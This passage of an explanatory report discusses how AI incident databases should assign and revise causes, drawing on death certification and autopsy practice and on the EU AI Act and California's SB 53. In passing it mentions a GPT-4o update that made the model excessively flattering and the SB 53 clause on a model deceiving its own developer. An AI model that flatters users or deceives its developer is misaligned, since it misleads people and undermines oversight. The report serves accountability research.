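| Misuse | 90 | 90 | 1.00 |

Model flaws seem to have risen by 13% between 2026 and 2027. The database recorded 450 in 2026 under the old rule and 340 in 2027 under the new one. The new rule yields two-thirds as many model flaws as the old one, so the comparable 2026 count is 300. Comparing the unadjusted counts would instead show a fall of 24%.

That rise is uncertain because the sample has only 200 incidents. Allowing for chance, the adjusted figure for 2026 could be anywhere from about 256 to 344. The editors can say that the 24% fall came from the new rule, but not that model flaws became more common. A sample of 2,000 incidents would narrow the range to about 286 to 314, but the whole AIID held fewer than 2,000 in March 2026. A database of that size should probably recode every incident affected by a rule change and republish the old years under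 the new rule.

The same editors should apply both rules, or the ratio will reflect differences between editors as well as between the rules. Some older records will lack facts that a new rule needs, such as who approved the system. Editors should mark those facts "not recorded" and leave the records out of both counts, because guesses would distort the ratio.

Software could do much of the recoding cheaply, but changing the software also changes the rules. In 1999 Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that its automated system had been wrongly assigning some deaths from other heart conditions to acute rheumatic fever. ONS now calls the published figures for that disease from 1993 to 1997 "highly unreliable". If a language model assigns the labels in an AI database, the record should include the model's version and instructions. Before replacing either, editors should code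 a sample with both the old and new versions.

The AIID's guide already covers some of what a database needs:

| What to do at a change | What the AIID's guide provides |
|---|---|
| Version the rules | Version number, date and list of changes, though Version 1 has no date |
| Code a sample both ways | No procedure |
| Publish the ratio | No procedure |
| Keep the original text | Editors save the full wording of each source and may not paraphrase it |
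| Mark the break in charts | No instruction for charts, but researchers should note the date of the data they use |

The guide also requires large cleanups to have a defined scope and a change record that editors can recover. Double coding would be fairly easy to add, because an editor could recode an old incident from the saved sources. ONS likewise keeps the words of the death certificate in one database and the codes in another.

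Publishing the double-coded records along with the ratio would help. CDC's *ICD9 ICD10 comparability file documentation* describes a file of such records for the American deaths. With a similar file for AI incidents, a researcher interested only in hospitals could calculate a ratio for hospital incidents.

On a chart, the line should break at the change, with both figures shown for the year that editors coded twice. A note beneath the chart should give the date of the change and the reason for it. ONS keeps a dated list of such changes, including events unrelated to the rules. In 1981, registration officers took industrial action and coroners' details did not arrive, so the figures for homicides and transport accidents were much too low. An AI database could similarly lose a major news source or half its editors, and its list should include the date of any such loss.

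## Who should assign the cause, and when it should be revised

A recorded cause can change when somebody learns more about the event, even if the rules stay the same. How often this happens depends on who wrote the record, what evidence they could see and whether anyone checked it afterwards.

### Who decides in a death

The doctor who treated the patient usually certifies the death. That doctor knows the medical history best, but may also be describing the results of their own care. Violent, sudden or unexplained deaths go to a coroner or medical examiner, who did not treat the patient and can order an autopsy. A coder then works from what the doctor, coroner or medical examiner wrote.

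Coders can't investigate a death, but they can ask for more information about it. *The impact of transition from paper to electronic death records* (Forthun, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in Norway. A program selects the underlying cause, and trained staff review the more complicated certificates, such as those for deaths from injuries. Between 2018 and 2023, the staff asked for more information about 2.9% of deaths. They might ask if the program had flagged the certificate, or if the only cause given for someone under 80 was ill-defined.

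Norway's electronic certificate also prompts the doctor, while they are still filling it in, for a more specific condition if they have entered only an ill-defined one. Vague causes made up 20.1% of underlying causes on electronic certificates and 25.6% on paper ones, and adjusting for age, sex and place of death hardly changed the gap. The prompt may not explain the whole difference, because the electronic form also suggests diagnoses as the doctor types, and its introduction came with training courses. But a prompt takes little effort to add, which is a further reason to put one on an AI incident form.

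### How far an autopsy changes the answer

An autopsy lets someone with better evidence check the cause of death a doctor assigned. *The value of autopsies for determining the cause of death* (2012) covers 1,773 hospital autopsies in Norway in 2005. The autopsy findings changed the recorded underlying cause in 61% of these deaths. In 32%, they moved the death to a different chapter of the ICD, for example from respiratory to circulatory disease.

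Other studies give lower figures, partly because they count different things. *Accidents and undetermined deaths* cites a systematic review in which a median of 23.5% of autopsies revealed an important diagnosis that doctors had missed, though individual studies ranged from 4.1% to 49.8%. In *Discrepancies between clinical diagnosis and hospital autopsy*, the autopsy matched the doctors' diagnosis in 73.9% of 1,112 cases.

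The choice of which deaths to autopsy probably isn't the main reason autopsies disagree with death certificates. Hospitals may reserve autopsies for puzzling deaths, which would make doctors look less accurate than they are. But the Norwegian paper cites a 1987 East German study in which almost everyone who died had an autopsy, and 30% of the deaths still moved to another ICD chapter.

*Discrepancies between clinical and autopsy diagnosis* (2005), a meta-analysis, concludes that at least a third of death certificates are likely to be wrong and that no one can tell beforehand which ones an autopsy will overturn. If AI incident records are similar, a database that re-examines only the suspicious ones will miss many errors. It should also re-examine some records chosen at random.

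Certificates are more reliable for some diseases than for others. *Misclassification of causes of death* compares certificates with autopsies for 268 former nuclear workers. The two agreed on the ICD chapter for 90% of the deaths that doctors had certified as cancer, but for only 38.5% of those certified as respiratory disease. In Norway, autopsies confirmed just 17 of 70 deaths from pneumonia. A Japanese study, *Accuracy of Death Certificates and Assessment of Factors for Misclassification*, found that certificates understated cancer's share of deaths by 5.3 percentage points in women and 6.1 in men. People who maintain an AI incident database could track which labels investigators most often overturn and warn readers about them.

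Two smaller results from Norway are also relevant to AI incidents. Blood clots in the lung were the recorded cause of 22 deaths both before and after autopsy, but only 5 deaths were in both groups. Doctors had attributed nine deaths to drug side effects or complications of treatment, and the registry changed all nine to a disease or a fracture after autopsy. Nine deaths are too few to generalise from, but they show that a closer look can clear a technology as well as implicate one.

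Autopsies can also be wrong. The Norwegian paper cites a 2006 study of autopsy reports for British coroners, in which 25% of the reports were rated poor or unacceptable. For the same reason, a second person should review an investigator's report on an AI incident.

### Amending the record

When Norway's registry receives an autopsy report, its staff build a "combined" certificate. They usually give priority to the autopsy but often keep some of the doctor's diagnoses that it does not mention. The original certificate is also kept, so researchers could compare the two. Bavaria also sends autopsy reports to its statistics office, which may then revise the official cause of death, according to *Place and cause of death among people with chronic neurological diseases*.

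A doctor who is waiting for test results may not know the cause of death when the certificate is due. American doctors can often enter "pending" and supply the cause later, and the North Dakota Health and Human Services handbook has a separate section on this supplemental cause. According to *Excess non-COVID-19 mortality in Norway 2020–2022*, Norway sends doctors automatic reminders if an electronic certificate has not arrived after 6, 10 and 60 days. The Norwegian registry treats a year's data as complete when it publishes the annual statistics, typically about six months into the next year, although autopsy results can arrive very late.

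An AI incident record could use the same devices. The clinic's record might develop like this:

| Time since the event | New evidence | Underlying cause on the record |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Local news story that the patient had used the chatbot | Pending |
| 6 weeks | Log of the conversation | Chatbot advised doubling the dose (provisional) |
| 8 months | Regulator's report on the clinic's settings | Clinic let a booking chatbot answer questions about medicines |

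Each version of a record should keep its date and supporting evidence so that people can later work out how often the first assigned cause was wrong. The annual table can use the causes on record at the closing date, and a note the following year can give the number that have changed since.

Editors also need to agree on what justifies a revision. New logs, an official finding or a correction by the original source would be good reasons. Editors should record a company's denial, but should not change the cause unless the denial comes with evidence. Someone must also have the duty to act on a review, which may otherwise change nothing, as with the restraint deaths in Maryland.

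### What each party can see and what it gains

No party to an AI incident combines a coroner's independence with a doctor's knowledge of the case.

| Party | What it can see | Answer that would suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training and recent changes; often the conversations | Misuse, or the deployer's choices |
| Deployer | Approvals, settings, staffing and complaints | Model flaw |
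| User or victim | Their own conversation and what they did next | Fault by a company that could pay compensation |
| Database editor | News reports and public documents | Any answer involving AI, since other events are out of scope |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | One that does not suggest it missed a warning |
| Independent investigator | Whatever the law or the company allows | Depends on who pays and who controls access |

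The developer usually has the best evidence about the model and a strong reason to interpret that evidence favourably. It may also not know the cause. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. OpenAI suggested that several changes, each apparently beneficial, may have combined to produce the effect. An outsider with only news reports would have been unlikely to discover this.

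A regulator can compare companies and demand documents, but it is not neutral either. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, warn that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could reflect badly on them. An outside investigator who depends on the company for access may be limited in what they can examine. For example, METR's staff could look into the Hugging Face attack only within dates that OpenAI chose.

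Several partial reports of an incident can add up to a fuller account. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States. Most reports reached the aviation authority through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had already filed. In the clinic case, the patient, the clinic and the developer could each report the event, and an editor could combine their accounts.

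The parties involved should supply the facts, and someone without a stake in the answer should select the underlying cause. A trained database editor is good enough for most incidents, but deaths and other serious harm should go to an investigator with the legal power to demand evidence. The same investigator could also handle a small random sample of the minor incidents.

### The evidence and who keeps it

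Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of evidence that an investigator needs to explain an incident with an AI agent. The list applies almost as well to incidents with chatbots.

| Evidence | What it could show in the clinic case | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The patient's exact question, the chatbot's standing instructions and its answer, with times | Developer or clinic |
| System documentation | Which version was running and what had changed since the last one | Developer |
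| Information about tools | Whether the chatbot could look up the patient's prescription, and whether the lookup failed | Clinic, developer or the tool's supplier |

The logs should cover every component, not only the final answer. If the model wrote "ask a nurse first" and a faulty filter removed the sentence, the model would look at fault to anyone who saw only the final answer. Some models also write out their reasoning before they act, which can reveal a false assumption. But Ezell and colleagues caution that this text does not always match the reasoning that produced the answer, so investigators need to check it against what the system did.

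Some of the evidence is private. Ezell and colleagues suggest that the incident report contain a redacted log, and that the company keep the full log for investigators who ask for it. Users also hold some of the evidence, such as the permissions they gave an agent on their own computer.

Developers may delete logs before anyone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. Suppose the clinic's developer deleted logs after 30 days and the patient complained after seven weeks. Unless the clinic had its own copy, the conversation would be gone and nobody could establish whether he had misread the advice.

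The logs contain what patients told the chatbot about their health, so keeping everything for years would be a poor solution. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default retention period that companies extend when someone needs to investigate, and longer storage for riskier uses such as financial decisions. Companies should stop deleting the relevant logs as soon as they receive any credible complaint, even if no one has decided yet whether the event counts as an incident.

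Investigators sometimes need to rerun the system, which requires the same model version and settings, including the random seed, a number that helps reproduce an answer that can change from run to run. In serious cases they may also need direct access to the model, perhaps on the company's premises.

### What companies now have to do

Under Article 73(6) of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate a serious incident without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives examples of such alterations, including software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified log files.

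A developer that discovers its chatbot is giving dangerous advice will want to fix it within the hour. The rule allows this, since the developer has to inform the authorities but does not have to wait for permission. The developer should also save a copy of the system before fixing it, because notifying a regulator does not preserve evidence. The rule applies only to providers, so it would not stop the clinic from changing its own settings without recording the old ones.

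Article 73(5) lets a provider send an incomplete first report if needed to meet the deadline, much like a death certificate marked "pending". For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, presumably because device law already requires reports of injuries. Few companies are likely to have these duties yet, because the EU has deferred its main requirements for high-risk systems.

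The EU has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. Under the third draft of its code of practice, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, companies would report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and provide a root-cause analysis that describes the system's outputs and the factors behind them. The final code of July 2025 kept a root-cause analysis. The Commission's reporting template for these models includes the dates the incident started, ended and was detected by the company. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end" could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

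California's SB 53 covers far fewer events. Developers of the most advanced models must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- deception by a model against its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, that materially increases catastrophic risk.

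Only the deception clause applies before anyone is harmed. The law requires a short, plain description of the incident rather than an analysis of its causes. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, although Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version had its own thresholds, such as 100 people killed or seriously injured.

The clinic case would probably fall outside both American laws, as would most incidents in public databases. No company therefore has a duty under these laws to find out what caused these incidents, and editors will often have no better source than press reports.

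### Learning and liability

A company's honest analysis of its own mistakes may be used against it in a lawsuit. Wei and Heim looked at incident reporting in nine American industries and found that systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to need opposite designs. They cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. They also warn that firms afraid of litigation may deliberately keep fewer records.

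American aviation assigns the two goals to different bodies. Pilots and others can report problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because it does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator may not use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, has no power to regulate or punish anyone. American law keeps the board's conclusions about probable cause out of lawsuits for damages, but lawyers can use its investigators' factual reports.

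This success has been hard to copy. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, but only 23 of 800 companies had joined it by 2022. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join one. The developers compete fiercely, guard their technical data and have almost no unions. In aviation, unions help to run some of the other reporting programmes. AI incidents also happen in every industry.

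Victims have a strong argument against protecting reports. A family that can't obtain a chatbot's logs may be unable to prove what happened. Companies also already have ways to keep such evidence private. According to Wei and Heim, manufacturers have used court orders and confidential settlements to avoid disclosing product defects.

Accountability can also prevent harm. Wei and Heim cite a study of American state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

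The best compromise is probably to protect a company's analysis, but not its evidence, from use in lawsuits. In the clinic case, the patient's lawyer could obtain the logs, the settings and the receptionist's note about the odd answer on antibiotics, but could not use the clinic's own report on what it should have done differently. A company that deleted or altered evidence would lose the protection. Managers would still have some reason to fear a candid report, since it might show a regulator where to look, but victims would keep nearly everything they can use now.

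Reports of near misses need the most protection and are the easiest to protect, because there is no victim whose claim might suffer. Near misses are also far more common than incidents that cause harm. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, while less than 1% caused major harm. A body that cannot fine anyone should collect near-miss reports, and reports of serious harm should go to the regulator.

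### Software that assigns causes

Programs such as Iris apply public rules to what a doctor has written, so anyone can trace how they produced a result. In Sweden, about 20% of registered causes differ from what the treating doctor recorded, according to *Cause of death and significant disease found at autopsy*. The rules often require coders to replace the doctor's answer, so this figure is not an error rate.

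*Review of the Asthma Mortality Rate for Minnesota Residents* (Brunner, Ross and Johnson, 2009) shows how a program can follow its rules and still give a wrong answer. In one year, 55 deaths among Minnesotans aged 55 or over had asthma as the underlying cause. Doctors had chosen asthma on 33 of the certificates. Automatic coding had selected it on the other 22 because the doctors had filled in the forms inconsistently. An expert panel had enough information to review 35 of the 55 deaths, and judged that asthma had caused only 2 of those 35.

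The software cannot have caused all of these errors. Even if the 35 included all 22 deaths where it had picked asthma, doctors must have chosen asthma in the other 13, and the panel confirmed at most 2 of those. Tests that compare one version of a program with another, such as the ONS's double coding, would not detect such errors because they measure consistency, not accuracy.

A language model that labels incidents from news stories has a harder task because it has to work out what led to what, as a certifier does, and then choose a category, as a coder does, without rules that anyone can inspect. The OECD monitor's entry on Luca Walker shows how this can go wrong. Sidhu and colleagues mention one researcher who used language models to suggest causes from incident reports, but there seems to be no published figure for how often such models identify the right cause.

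A database can measure this for itself. Suppose two editors independently label 200 random incidents, settle their disagreements and compare the result with a language model's labels:

| Editors' label | Incidents | Model gave the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 100 | 96 |
| Model flaw | 80 | 72 |
| Deployment choice | 20 | 6 |
| Total | 200 | 174 |

The language model agrees with the editors 87% of the time but finds only 30% of the deployment choices, so a table built from its labels could badly undercount them. The database should publish the share of cases the model finds for each label and have a person check the labels where that share is low.

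The model's labels can match the editors' and still be wrong, because both may be based on the same misleading article. Once there are enough full investigations, comparing the labels with their findings would serve the same purpose as checking death certificates against autopsies.

Two tests that take less work could run every month. In one, the language model labels the same articles twice, which shows how often its labels change. In the other, an editor removes every sentence about causes from some articles before the model reads them. The correct label for those articles is "unknown", so any cause the model names is a guess.
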